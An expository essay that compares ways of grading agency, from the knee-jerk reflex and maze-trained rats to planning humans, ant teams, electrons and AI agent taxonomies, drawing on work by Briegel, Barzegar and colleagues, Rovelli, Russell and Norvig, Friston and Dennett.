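# Grading agency from reflexes to the simulation of possible futures

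## The two ends of the range and what lies between them

In the broadest sense, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Philosophers, biologists, physicists and engineers disagree about how much more a system needs to count as an agent. Some reserve the term for creatures that act on intentions, while others extend it to bacteria and robots. One way to compare these systems is to grade them by what happens between input and action. The range runs from systems that only react to their current input, at the lower end, to systems that simulate possible futures before they act, at the upper end.

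### Three systems in a changed situation

A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap. The tap stretches the thigh muscle, and a sensory nerve cell carries the signal to the spinal cord, where it connects directly to a motor nerve cell that makes the muscle contract. The contraction starts about 18 milliseconds after the stretch, and the leg kicks. If there were a stool in front of the shin, the same tap would produce the same kick and the patient would get a bruise, because the circuit between tendon and muscle receives no information about the stool.

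Psychologists have long trained rats in a plus-maze, which has four arms in the shape of a cross. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a version in which the rat always starts from the north arm and always finds food in the west arm, so it learns to turn right at the junction. During this training, a rat that has learned a movement behaves the same as one that has learned a place. To tell them apart, the experimenter starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that has learned the movement turns right again and ends up in the east arm, where it has never found food. A rat that has learned the place turns left and reaches the west arm.

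Goodman reviewed these experiments, which go back to the 1940s, and found that most rats go to the place after limited training and repeat the turn after extensive training. But stress and a room with few landmarks both push rats toward the fixed turn, and some recent studies found the shift only in males. Still, the same animal can behave one way early in training and the other way later, so a grade has to apply to a system at a particular time and in a particular task.

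The third case is a person who walks to the station every morning and one day finds her usual street closed. She pictures the way over the bridge, remembers that the market blocks it on Thursdays, and rejects it without trying it. She then pictures the path along the canal and takes it.

Brain scans partly support this description. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* cites an experiment in which Brown and colleagues scanned people who were finding their way through a virtual environment. While participants were still planning, the researchers could identify their destination from activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, even when starting points and routes differed. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that the hippocampus supports imagining the route. However, the scans show only that the brain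 represents the goal in advance, not that the person imagined the steps toward it.

### The basic terms

A *percept* is an input that a system receives from its surroundings at one moment: the stretch of the tendon, the view from the junction of the maze, the barrier across the street. An *action* is what the system then does, such as the kick, the turn or the walk along the canal. A *policy* is the rule that links the two. Briegel and De las Cuevas (2013), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, a paper that they first circulated in 2011, write it as a conditional probability:

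$$P^{(t)}(a \mid s)$$

This is the probability that the agent takes action *a* at time *t*, given percept *s*. For the knee, the probability of a kick given a firm tap stays close to 1. For the rat, the probability of a right turn at the junction might start near one half and rise toward 1 with training.

The small *t* marks the policy's dependence on time. If the same percept leads to different behaviour in March than it did in January, the system has probably carried the effect of earlier inputs forward in its *internal state*. This state can be the strength of a connection between nerve cells, a number in a computer's memory or a recollection of market days. Briegel and De las Cuevas likewise treat the dependence on time as a sign of memory. They also point out that a policy describes an agent only from outside, and that an internal description has to explain how memory produces the policy's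 probabilities. The two kinds of rat show why both descriptions are necessary. They had the same policy for every percept that came up in training, and differed only in what they would do from an arm where they had never started.

A *world model* is an internal structure from which a system can work out what would follow from an action. The rat that turns left seems to have one, of the kind psychologists call a cognitive map. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes such a map as an internal representation of places and their relations that does not depend on the animal's current location. It also gives a reason for caution about the evidence for such maps. In 1946, Edward Tolman and his colleagues blocked the path that rats had learned to take to food and opened a fan of new paths. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led almost straight to the food's old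 location. Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies of this design, including the original. Only 17% of the 47 experiments in these studies showed shortcutting above chance.

A rat can therefore reach the right place without a map. Goodman makes a related point about an early plus-maze study that had a single visible landmark. The animals seemed to know the place, but they may instead have been running toward the landmark out of habit.

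*Simulation* means running through possible events internally so that the result can affect the choice of action. A world model makes simulation possible but does not guarantee it, just as someone can own a road map without tracing routes on it. The rat that turns left may only be heading for a known location, whereas the person on her way to the station compares two journeys that she has not made that day.

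People seem to build simulated futures from memory. *Time in mind*, a review of January 2026, presents the hypothesis that the memory of particular events serves mainly as a store of details, which people can recombine into events that have not happened. On this view, memory is prone to error because its main function is not exact reproduction. People also differ in how far ahead they simulate. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a 2025 study, used a game to measure how far ahead people plan. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, planned less far ahead than patients with damage elsewhere. The study did not find a reliable difference between them and healthy people of the same age, so it gives only weak evidence that this one area sets the depth of planning.

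### Briegel's contrast between reflex and projection

Hans Briegel, a physicist at the University of Innsbruck, approached the range through the problem of free will. He wanted to know how anything that obeys physical law at every scale could have room to choose. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (Briegel, 2011), a preprint he published in revised form in 2012, he looks for the answer in how a system organises its memory.

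He argues that memory alone is not enough. The roundworm *C. elegans* and the sea slug *Aplysia* both learn, since experience reshapes their nerve circuits, yet their actions "remain simple reflexes to environmental stimuli". Briegel and De las Cuevas explain this by separating two time scales. Learning changes the circuit slowly, while the reflex runs through it quickly. When the animal acts, its response depends on the stimulus and on the circuit as it is at that moment, with no further processing in between.

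On Briegel's account, more complex animals have a platform on which memories can become active while the muscles stay still. This makes them less dependent on the present stimulus, but an agent that only replays old episodes will still repeat old patterns of behaviour. Briegel therefore adds variation. In projective simulation, the model he built with De las Cuevas, the agent moves at random through remembered episodes and can also compose fictitious ones, which can trigger real actions in the same way. In Briegel's words, the agent "projects itself into conceivable future situations", and these influence how it acts.

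Randomness might make behaviour erratic without making it any freer, and Briegel accepts that random action is not free action. He replies that the variations in his model stay close to past experience that has worked well, so they give the agent new options worth considering, whereas random changes to an ordinary program might break it. This explains why the variations could be useful but leaves open whether usefulness amounts to freedom. The grading of agency does not depend on the answer.

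Briegel claims only that engineers could build an artificial agent that works this way, not that brains do. In his remarks about worms and primates, he interprets what neurobiologists already knew, and he reports no experiment that would place a given species on the range.

Even a reflex at the lower end of the range can depend on more than the present percept. *Heksor*, a paper on how the nervous system produces and maintains learned behaviour, discusses the electrical counterpart of the knee jerk, which researchers trigger by stimulating the nerve directly. Signals from the brain influence this two-neuron pathway, and training can make the response larger or smaller. Training one leg usually leaves the reflex in the other leg nearly the same, yet it changes both sides of the spinal cord. A response that depends only on the present percept is therefore an idealisation. It describes a pathway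 over a short time, while the rest of the nervous system stays the same.

### A definition and a ladder of levels

In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) made Briegel's two phrases, about simple reflexes and about projection into conceivable situations, the extremes of a spectrum. They did this because several interpretations of quantum mechanics refer to observers or agents, and physicists do not agree on what would count as one. They wanted a standard between that of the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who counts every interacting system, and that of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators, who require at least a minimal form of consciousness.

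They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings in doing so, and uses that modelling when it later interacts with them. Any sorting or structuring of incoming data counts as modelling. The definition excludes a system that never interacts with anything outside itself, however complex it is internally. It also excludes a system that interacts but lacks the internal structure to organise what it receives, and one that stores information but never uses it. The material makes no difference, so whether a given animal, machine or particle qualifies is an empirical question (they take seriously the case of a single electron). The requirement of later use also gives the definition a thin notion of a norm, because the model has something to be useful for.

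Above this minimum they distinguish levels, according to what the modelling involves.

A system that **categorises inputs** sorts them into kinds, and the kind affects what it does next. A stone warms up in the sun but does not sort the sunlight. Unlike bare interaction, categorising gives structure to the information.

**Feedback among internal models.** At this level, the result of one classification affects another. A person who has decided that the shape ahead is a road barrier will more readily take the orange blur beside it for a workman. Barzegar and colleagues use *feedback* to mean this kind of internal loop. More often, the word means that an action's effects return to the system as input that corrects the next action, as when a thermostat responds to the room that its own heater has warmed.

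The system stores patterns from its own history, including its past inputs and outputs, and gives them weights. When a new input arrives, it selects a pattern by weight and acts accordingly, so its response no longer depends only on the current input.

**Invented scenarios that guide action.** The system composes patterns it has never experienced and uses them to predict or simulate what will happen next. Possible events that have not occurred can now affect what it does. The person choosing between the bridge and the canal belongs here, at least if one of the journeys is new to her.

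Barzegar and colleagues count the last of these as an extension of the level before it, and the border between the two is not sharp. Later in the paper, they already call an agent forward-looking once it relies on its stored history. This is reasonable, since a record of which events followed which is enough for a crude forecast. A stricter test is whether the system can produce a sequence it has never been through.

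The sea slug *Aplysia*, lower in the range, is a harder case. It carries its past in altered nerve connections. Briegel calls the resulting behaviour a reflex, but those connections could also be described as stored history with weights, which would move the slug up two levels. The definitions do not settle its level, which depends on whether the slug can retrieve its past separately from the response. Only evidence about the inside of the system can show that.

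Barzegar and colleagues also suggest that a different kind of probability fits each level. A system with only internal feedback can be described only by its objective tendencies to respond in certain ways. A system that weighs its own record can have probabilities that the available evidence largely fixes. Once a system assigns probabilities to imagined events, the evidence no longer fully fixes them, and they depend partly on something particular to the agent, much like a personal degree of belief. Barzegar and colleagues offer this as a sketch, and it should probably be treated as one. Their own example of a spam filter shows that a system can calculate with probabilities without believing anything to any degree.

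### Whether something is an agent, and how far along it lies

Barzegar and colleagues propose a threshold above which agency comes in degrees. Their proposal combines the question of what a system contains with the question of whether to call it an agent. These are better kept separate, because people can agree on the first and still disagree on the second.

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of its actions, meaning models of what would happen if it did this or that. On that view the threshold for agency lies near the upper end of the range, and a rat that only repeats a right turn shows no agency in doing so. Briegel and Müller (2015), in *A Chance for Attributable Agency*, start instead from everyday usage. They describe agents as things that react to stimuli in flexible yet sensible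 ways, and note that people ascribe agency to most if not all animals and to some robots. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says that philosophers who start at the top of the range, with human intentional action as their model, find it difficult to give a positive account of the more elementary forms.

These writers can accept the same facts about the rat and still disagree about where the threshold for agency lies, because that depends partly on what one uses the word "agent" for. The rat's position on the range depends on how it behaves from a new starting arm and on what happens in its brain. Evidence bears more directly on this grading than on the threshold, so most of the effort should go into grading.

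A single scale may not be enough to grade agency. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, treats agency as having several dimensions. One is the sophistication of the mechanisms that produce goal-directed behaviour, which roughly corresponds to the range from reflex to simulation. Another is coherence, meaning that a system's actions do not undermine one another. Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends, and has to trade one against the other in a fairly stable way. A system could simulate the future very well at each moment and still achieve little because its goals keep changing. Shea argues that this danger grows as the mechanisms for choosing actions become more complex, so it matters most at the upper end of the range.

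Placing a system on the range takes four steps, and their order matters. The investigator first decides what counts as the system. The arc through the spinal cord is a plain reflex, but the patient can plan a holiday, so the same kick gets a different grade depending on whether the system is the arc or the patient. The second step is to choose a scale, because published rankings divide the range at different points and a "third level" in one may be a second in another. The investigator then tests for each level, using situations in which systems with and without the extra structure would behave differently, such as the new starting arm for the rat. The last step is to ask whose norms, or standards of success and failure, apply. A rat that turns right into an empty arm has failed to find food, but it has correctly performed the movement its trainer rewarded.

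## Marking off the system and setting the lower limit

Longhorn crazy ants are only about 2.5 millimetres long, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, but a team of them can carry home food far too large for one ant. Before grading this behaviour, an investigator has to decide whether the system is a single ant or the whole team. Barzegar and colleagues count both the ant and the anthill as agents, depending on what one is looking at. They hold that an agent is always part of a larger system, and that the line between the two need not be permanently fixed.

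### How the boundary changes the grade

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, researchers gave ants and people the same "piano-movers" puzzle, which requires manoeuvring a large load to a target. Ants did better in larger groups, while people did worse. The researchers found that a single ant could not grasp the puzzle as a whole, but a group held short-term memory in its "internally ordered state", so its past could influence its next move even if no single ant remembered it.

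If the system is one ant, the pull of its nest mates is a percept, and any memory behind that pull belongs to the surroundings. If the system is the team, the same memory is internal state, so the team responds to more than its present input. The team can therefore get a higher grade than the ant for the same few seconds of movement.

A system's percepts also depend on where its boundary is drawn. Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, found that ants carrying a load use their numbers to extend their sensing range, so the team senses more of the ground than any single ant does.

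An ant can get a low grade in this task without being a simple creature. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* deals with another species, *Temnothorax rugatulus*, whose colonies choose nest sites collectively. The evidence increasingly suggests that single workers can still compare sites, although some biologists had argued that they lost this ability because the colony does it for them. According to *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap*, this is probably because group behaviour evolved after individual cognition, so each animal often has the abilities that the group needs. Ants differ in this respect from the neurons in a brain. Investigators therefore have to test the ant and the colony separately.

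Engineers face the same choice with artificial systems. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, describe a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. Engineers can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers. In the second case, the output of the earlier layers becomes input from the agent's surroundings, and the agent's optimal policy can be different even though the program is the same.

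One remedy is to declare the boundary in advance, as the test in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) requires. The experimenter specifies the boundary, the scale of observation and the period over which effects count, then intervenes at random on one side and measures how much the other side's responses differ. This makes the result reproducible, but it does not show that the experimenter chose the best boundary.

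### Four lower limits

Once the system is marked off, we can ask how little it can contain and still count as an agent. Rovelli (2020) gives the least demanding answer in *Agency in Physics*. He writes that, in a wide sense, any physical system can be called an agent if it acts on another and affects it.

Rovelli's reason comes from how physicists describe the world. A gas heats up when something compresses it, whether that is a person pushing a piston or a wind driving air down a mountainside. We call the person or the wind an agent because our description of the gas starts there and ignores earlier physical causes. For Rovelli, agency always involves ignoring some physical links.

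Barzegar and colleagues treat this wide sense as Rovelli's account of agency, but Rovelli also distinguishes narrower senses. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an "external agent", because we disregard the reasons for its motion. A computer that controls a door is an "internal agent", whose workings we could reconstruct. A person deciding whether to open the door is an "independent agent", whose workings are too complex for us to reconstruct.

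Rovelli finds independent agency the most interesting and builds a physical model to show how little it requires. A hot body occasionally touches a colder one that consists of *N* parts, and typically passes some heat to one of them at random. Before the contact all the parts have the same energy, and afterwards one of them has more. The contact has thus selected one of *N* alternatives, which generates

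$$I = \log_2 N$$

bits of information, or one bit if there are two parts. The information comes at the cost of an increase in entropy, so there can be no choice without a difference in temperature. Rovelli uses the model to explain why agents affect the future and not the past. For grading it is less useful, since the hot body neither sorts its inputs nor needs any record of what it did. Barzegar and colleagues object that such a thin notion of agency adds nothing to the notion of interaction.

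They set their own lower limit higher. Besides categorising information and using it later, an agent must have parts, because something without parts has no internal structure for organising the information it receives.

Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, also require the parts to form a whole. They point out that researchers usually take the border between an agent and its environment for granted, and they want the system's own causal structure to determine it. Their method comes from integrated information theory, which one of them, Tononi, originally developed as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much of a system's causal influence on itself would disappear with a cut at the system's weakest point. Φ is above zero only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by it.

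The team applied this to a simulated creature that moves left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others, and does so correctly 97.7% of the time. It has two sensors, three inner elements that all influence one another, and two motors. The sensors feed the inner elements, which drive the motors, and no connections run back. The causal border therefore encloses only the three inner elements. The sensors and motors technically belong to the environment, which is odd for a theory of agents because the motors move the creature.

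Albantakis and colleagues have a second reason for looking at wholes. To move left, the creature must have one motor on and the other off. If we analyze the individual logic gates in its brain, each motor's state has its own cause, and nothing explains why the two states occur together. Analyzing the larger elements does reveal a joint cause. But even this method leaves some choice about the boundary. The three inner elements consist of 43 logic gates, and the team could not check every grouping of them, so a smaller group might have a higher Φ.

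The 2020 work places a causal border around a set of elements if adding or removing any element would lower the set's Φ. For consciousness, the theory also requires the set to have the highest Φ among all overlapping sets and at all scales. Barzegar and colleagues' reading, that this approach makes consciousness a condition of agency, therefore goes further than the 2020 work.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) sets the most demanding limit. An agent must build a world model, use it to predict the likely outcome of each available action, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes.

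Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. Exercise is worth +5 to her and getting wet −10, so a walk in the rain is worth −5 and a dry walk +5. If the chance of rain is 0.8, the expected utility of walking is

$$(0.8 \times -5) + (0.2 \times 5) = -3$$

and she should take the bus if its expected utility is higher. To compare the two options she has to run each of them on its own copy of her world model. This matters because quantum mechanics forbids the copying of unknown quantum states, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a purely quantum system cannot be an agent in their sense. Even with an unlimited supply of perfect copies, it could not reliably compare the simulated outcomes and carry out the best action.

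They allow that other fields may need other concepts of agency. They chose this one because they want to explain the agency people show when they deliberate, an aim that excludes thermostats and self-maintaining systems. In support, they cite experiments by Kulakova and colleagues in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they could choose between actions with different outcomes. These experiments are evidence about what agency feels like to humans, but they do not show that an animal that never compares outcomes lacks agency.

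Pacherie sees a difficulty in starting from human intentional action, and the standard theory illustrates it. This theory explains an intentional action by the mental states that cause it, such as a desire for coffee and a belief that there is some in the kitchen. If a system has no such states, the theory can be used only to establish that they are missing. Neither a rat's habitual right turn in a maze nor the fall of a stone then counts as an intentional action, and the theory provides no way to distinguish them. A grading needs to describe what the rat has and the stone lacks. This favours a low limit, provided that it still excludes something.

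### The electron and the knee jerk

The electron is a good test of whether Barzegar and colleagues' limit excludes anything. They first rule out elementary particles, which by definition have no parts, and suggest that a system of four electrons might have enough structure to qualify. But they also allow a single electron to qualify if it can categorise its surroundings using its spin and position, two separate ways in which its state can vary. Whether the electron counts as simple or complex thus depends on how it is described. They apply the same reasoning to an atom, which can qualify as a collection of particles but not as a single unit.

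They do not work out how an electron would categorise anything. Perhaps a magnetic field changes the direction of the electron's spin, and the spin then affects how a second, uneven field pushes it. An earlier encounter would then influence a later one, but the same is true of very many things. For example, a metal ball that has expanded in the sun no longer fits through a ring that it passed through that morning. If this is categorisation, the limit is barely higher than Rovelli's.

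A stricter definition might require that the system be able to make mistakes. A spam filter can put a genuine email in the junk folder, but no response of the electron's spin to a magnetic field would count as wrong. However, mistakes presuppose a standard of correctness, and Barzegar and colleagues want as minimal a notion of a norm as possible.

The no-cloning theorem is another reason for doubt. An isolated electron is a purely quantum system, so in general it cannot copy the state of whatever it meets. As Adlam and colleagues point out, such a system might instead take over the state entirely, but then the state would no longer be in the environment for the system to act on. This objection is not conclusive, because rough sorting may not need a full copy.

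Even so, the electron does not refute the definition. Barzegar and colleagues set out to find a bare minimum, and they concede that calling an electron an agent is counterintuitive. They can leave it at the lowest level and use the higher levels for the distinctions that matter. This is mostly harmless for grading, because an electron at the bottom of the scale does not affect the difference between a rat and a person. It is more damaging to their other aim of finding a middle position between Rovelli and Tononi, because that requires the lower limit itself to exclude some systems.

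It is also unclear whether a pure reflex lies within their range or just below it. They name simple reflexes as one extreme of the spectrum, which suggests that reflexes belong to it. But their definition requires a system to organise information for use in "successive interaction" with its surroundings. The spinal circuit behind the knee jerk does, in a way, sort taps by whether they are strong enough to produce a kick. This meets the definition if the kick itself counts as the next interaction, but not if the circuit has to keep something from one tap and use it at the next, since a pure reflex depends only on the present percept.

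Other accounts more clearly exclude simple reflexes from agency. By Albantakis and colleagues' measure, a one-way circuit from tendon to muscle has a Φ of zero and forms no agent. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, place simple reflexes in the lowest of three classes and hold that only systems in the highest class can have agency. It still seems best to keep the pure reflex as the scale's zero point, which people who refuse to call it agency can also use.

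### Whether agency depends on the observer

The four limits all refer to something in the system or in its physical relations, although Rovelli's also depends on what an observer leaves out. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the observer a larger role. When we take what he called the *intentional stance*, we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. When we take the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from physical laws and from what it is made of. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because supposing that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case. We can say that it starts heating when the room is too cold, or that it tries to keep the room near a set temperature, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

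Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly by the outputs it gives for its inputs, and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. The observer starts with even odds between the two and updates them on the observed behaviour:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

Here $M_g$ is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, if the system is an agent. It is a weighted average over all the agents that the observer considers possible. $M_d$ is the same quantity for devices.

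They tried this on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was much more probable.

In another trial, the result depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The device description won by a wide margin when the observer considered only agents that keep a single goal. If the observer also allowed for agents that occasionally change goals, the agent description won by a wide margin for the same moves.

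The calculation does not measure where a system falls between reflex and simulation. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Without its usual search through future moves, the network is entirely reactive, yet it is much simpler to describe it as wanting to win at Go than to list the weights that determine its moves. A system can therefore count as an agent by this calculation and still be at the reactive end of the range. The calculation also requires a clearly identified system to start with, so it does not help determine the system's boundary.

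Abel and colleagues generalise the point. They start from four conditions for agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that one can judge each condition only relative to a prior choice, and they call the set of these choices a reference frame. Since agency consists of all four conditions, they conclude that it is also relative to a reference frame.

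The neural network example supports their claim about boundaries. They argue that whether a system is the source of its action depends on which variables the causal model includes. Whether it has goals depends on a principle for excluding trivial ones, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so.

The argument about adaptation is weaker because "adapt" has two meanings. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense that its output for a given input can change. Once investigators say which meaning they intend, whether the system adapts is a question of fact. This distinction separates a reflex from learned behaviour, so the grading can include it.

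Kagan and colleagues reply that if agency depended on the frame, it would be a property of the perspective rather than the system, and so could not serve as an objective feature. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly objects that the results of observer-based approaches may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. The two-balloon trial shows that this can happen.

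However, the reply is weak as an objection to Abel and colleagues, because a fact can be relative and still objective. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and anyone can check both facts. Similarly, it can be an objective fact that a team of ants has a kind of memory that a single ant lacks.

The comparison with motion is limited, though, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, and they leave open how to choose among them. If any frame were as good as any other, Kagan and colleagues would be right to worry, because one could make almost anything an agent by choosing a suitable frame.

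Their own classification also has this problem. They acknowledge that the boundaries of nested systems are fuzzy. They also put the on/off thermostat in their lowest class and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which is also an on/off controller, in the middle one. Separating them would make sense if the switch's current position counted as internal state for only one of them, but that is a choice about how to describe a thermostat.

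A grade is therefore objective only relative to a stated boundary, period and kind of change. The ant and the team can get different grades without contradiction because they are different systems. If two investigators agree on all three choices and still grade the team differently, at least one of them is wrong about the ants.

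## Choosing a scale: the main rankings compared

Two investigators who agree on where a system begins and ends can still grade it differently if they use different scales. A thermostat is at the bottom of one published scale, as a reactive system, and some way up another, as a system with a purpose. Both grades can be correct because the scales rank systems by different properties. A grader therefore needs to know what each scale ranks by and what moves a system up a step.

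### Ranking by behaviour

The earliest of these scales came out of the Second World War. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, by Pickering, recounts how Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where a plane would be when a shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they then worked out a classification that would apply equally to machines and animals. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers only how a system's output relates to its input, not its internal structure.

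"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) classifies behaviour through a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the system supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a final state. A clock's movement is orderly but leads to no particular end, so it is not purposeful. Some purposeful behaviour runs without feedback once it has started. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. A target-seeking torpedo uses feedback, steering by signals from its target. Behaviour with feedback can also be predictive. A cat runs toward where the mouse will be, while an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

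The paper then divides prediction into orders. The cat has to foresee only the mouse's path, while someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Shooting with a bow requires a still higher order of prediction. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably does not allow predictions of the third or fourth order. They suggested that this limit might be part of what separates humans from other mammals, but reported no experiment testing either idea.

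The order of a prediction depends on how many things the system has to foresee, not on how far ahead it looks or how it makes the prediction. A cat could achieve first-order prediction with a fixed rule for running ahead of moving prey, without simulating the chase. The grade also depends on the task. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that a bloodhound following a trail predicts nothing, because it can smell where the scent is but not how the quarry is moving. The scale doesn't take learning into account, so a machine that predicts with fixed settings could rank above a rat that learns.

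### Ranking by internal parts

Engineers can usually see how their own programs choose actions, so they can rank the programs by what they contain. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig do this in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with an automated taxi as the main example.

The simplest taxi is a *simple reflex agent*, which applies rules to its current percept, such as braking when the car in front is braking. This fails with older cars whose tail lights and brake lights look alike in a single video frame. A *model-based reflex agent* adds internal state, such as the previous frame, so it can notice that two red lights have just come on. It also has some knowledge of how the world changes, but uses it only to work out the present situation and still chooses its action by rule.

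At a junction, the correct turn depends on where the passenger wants to go, so even a perfect description of the present is not enough to choose it. A *goal-based agent* uses its model to predict the result of each turn and takes one that leads to the destination. A *utility-based agent* also scores the outcomes, so it can trade speed against safety or weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

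The main step toward simulation is from model-based reflex agents to goal-based agents, because goal-based agents are the first to consider the consequences of possible actions when choosing. Adding utility lets an agent judge outcomes more finely but gives it no new way to predict them.

Russell and Norvig also describe an agent that shows why they rank by parts. It looks up every action in a table that has an entry for each possible sequence of percepts. If *P* is the set of possible percepts and *T* is the number of percepts in the agent's lifetime, the table needs

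$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |P|^{t}$$

entries. With the right entries, it would behave exactly like a planner without ever planning. For chess it would need at least 10<sup>150</sup> entries, and the observable universe has fewer than 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody will build one. In a very small world, however, an engineer could build such a table, and an observer could not tell it from a planner.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his co-authors also rank by internal processing, but they use only three classes. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, work within a theory that describes a system as acting to avoid surprising inputs, on the basis of an internal model of what causes them. A *reactive* system brings about the sensations that it predicts now, without anticipating later ones. A *sentient* system works out what it would observe after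 each available action. They define the word narrowly here, and it does not imply that the system feels anything. An *intentional* system also has a goal state, perhaps many steps away, and works backward from it. For the two higher classes, the probability of choosing an option *u* is

$$P(u) = \sigma(-G) \quad \text{(sentient)}, \qquad P(u) = \sigma(-G - H) \quad \text{(intentional)}$$

The function σ turns scores into probabilities, so options with a lower total become more likely. *G* combines risk (how far the expected observations differ from the preferred ones) and ambiguity (how uncertain the observations would be even if the state of the world were known). *H* penalizes options that would cut the system off from its goal.

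In 2022, researchers announced that nerve cells in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong and called the cells' behaviour sentient. Others objected, and the proposal responds to that dispute. In Friston and colleagues' simulation of the experiment, an agent without a goal state learned the game but failed at a harder version, and adding the penalty *H* restored its performance. They conclude that the real cultures may be sentient by their definition but not intentional. They add that insects might be sentient and mammals intentional, which illustrates the definitions but is not based on tests of either group.

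Learning does not move a system up this scale. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the program stores a value for each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest value. Friston and his co-authors call such a program reactive, however long it has trained. Some other reinforcement learning methods learn a world model and plan with it, so they go too far when they say that reinforcement learning cannot explain the higher classes. Their argument covers only the methods without such a model.

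### Ranking by evolutionary order

Other rankings follow the order in which abilities are thought to have evolved. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) imagines a tower in which every floor works by trial and error. The floors differ in where the trials take place and who suffers from the errors.

*Darwinian creatures* have designs fixed at birth, and natural selection removes the bad ones. *Skinnerian creatures*, which Dennett names after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions during their lives and repeat those that a built-in mechanism reinforces. This works well unless an early error is fatal. *Popperian creatures* test actions in an "inner environment" that contains information about the outer one. In Karl Popper's phrase, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also equip their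 inner environment with tools that others have designed, above all words.

In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) checks this order against what biologists know about animals. He adds *Humean creatures*, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did with the bell and the food. In a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates, the animals known to learn by trial and error were a subset of those known to learn by association. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* learned associations, but the review listed no trial-and-error learning in worms. The lower floors seem to be in the right order, although some of the gaps may exist only because nobody has done or published the experiments.

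Godfrey-Smith thinks that above the tower's Skinnerian floor, abilities branch instead of following a single order. Animals can have abstraction, causal reasoning, imitation and mental maps in different combinations. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects, whatever their sizes, and they seem to map their surroundings, but they may lack a rich notion of cause. New Caledonian crows, which are known for using tools, failed a test that required them to see how an effect came about and then produce it themselves, while two-year-old children passed it.

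Godfrey-Smith also disputes Dennett's standard for a Popperian creature. Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian if it uses information from its surroundings to filter which new actions it tries, and fish meet that standard. Godfrey-Smith replies that simple association can do this filtering. He requires something inside the animal that assesses consequences, and by that standard only humans clearly qualify, though some mammals and birds might.

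Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, later softened the borders between his creatures, calling them caricatures and describing cases in between. For example, a rat that falls ill once after eating something will avoid that food from then on. Not having to repeat a harmful error is one benefit of internal testing, but the rat gets it from an association that is easy to fool. Dennett calls this a "cheap substitute" for a model with more understanding.

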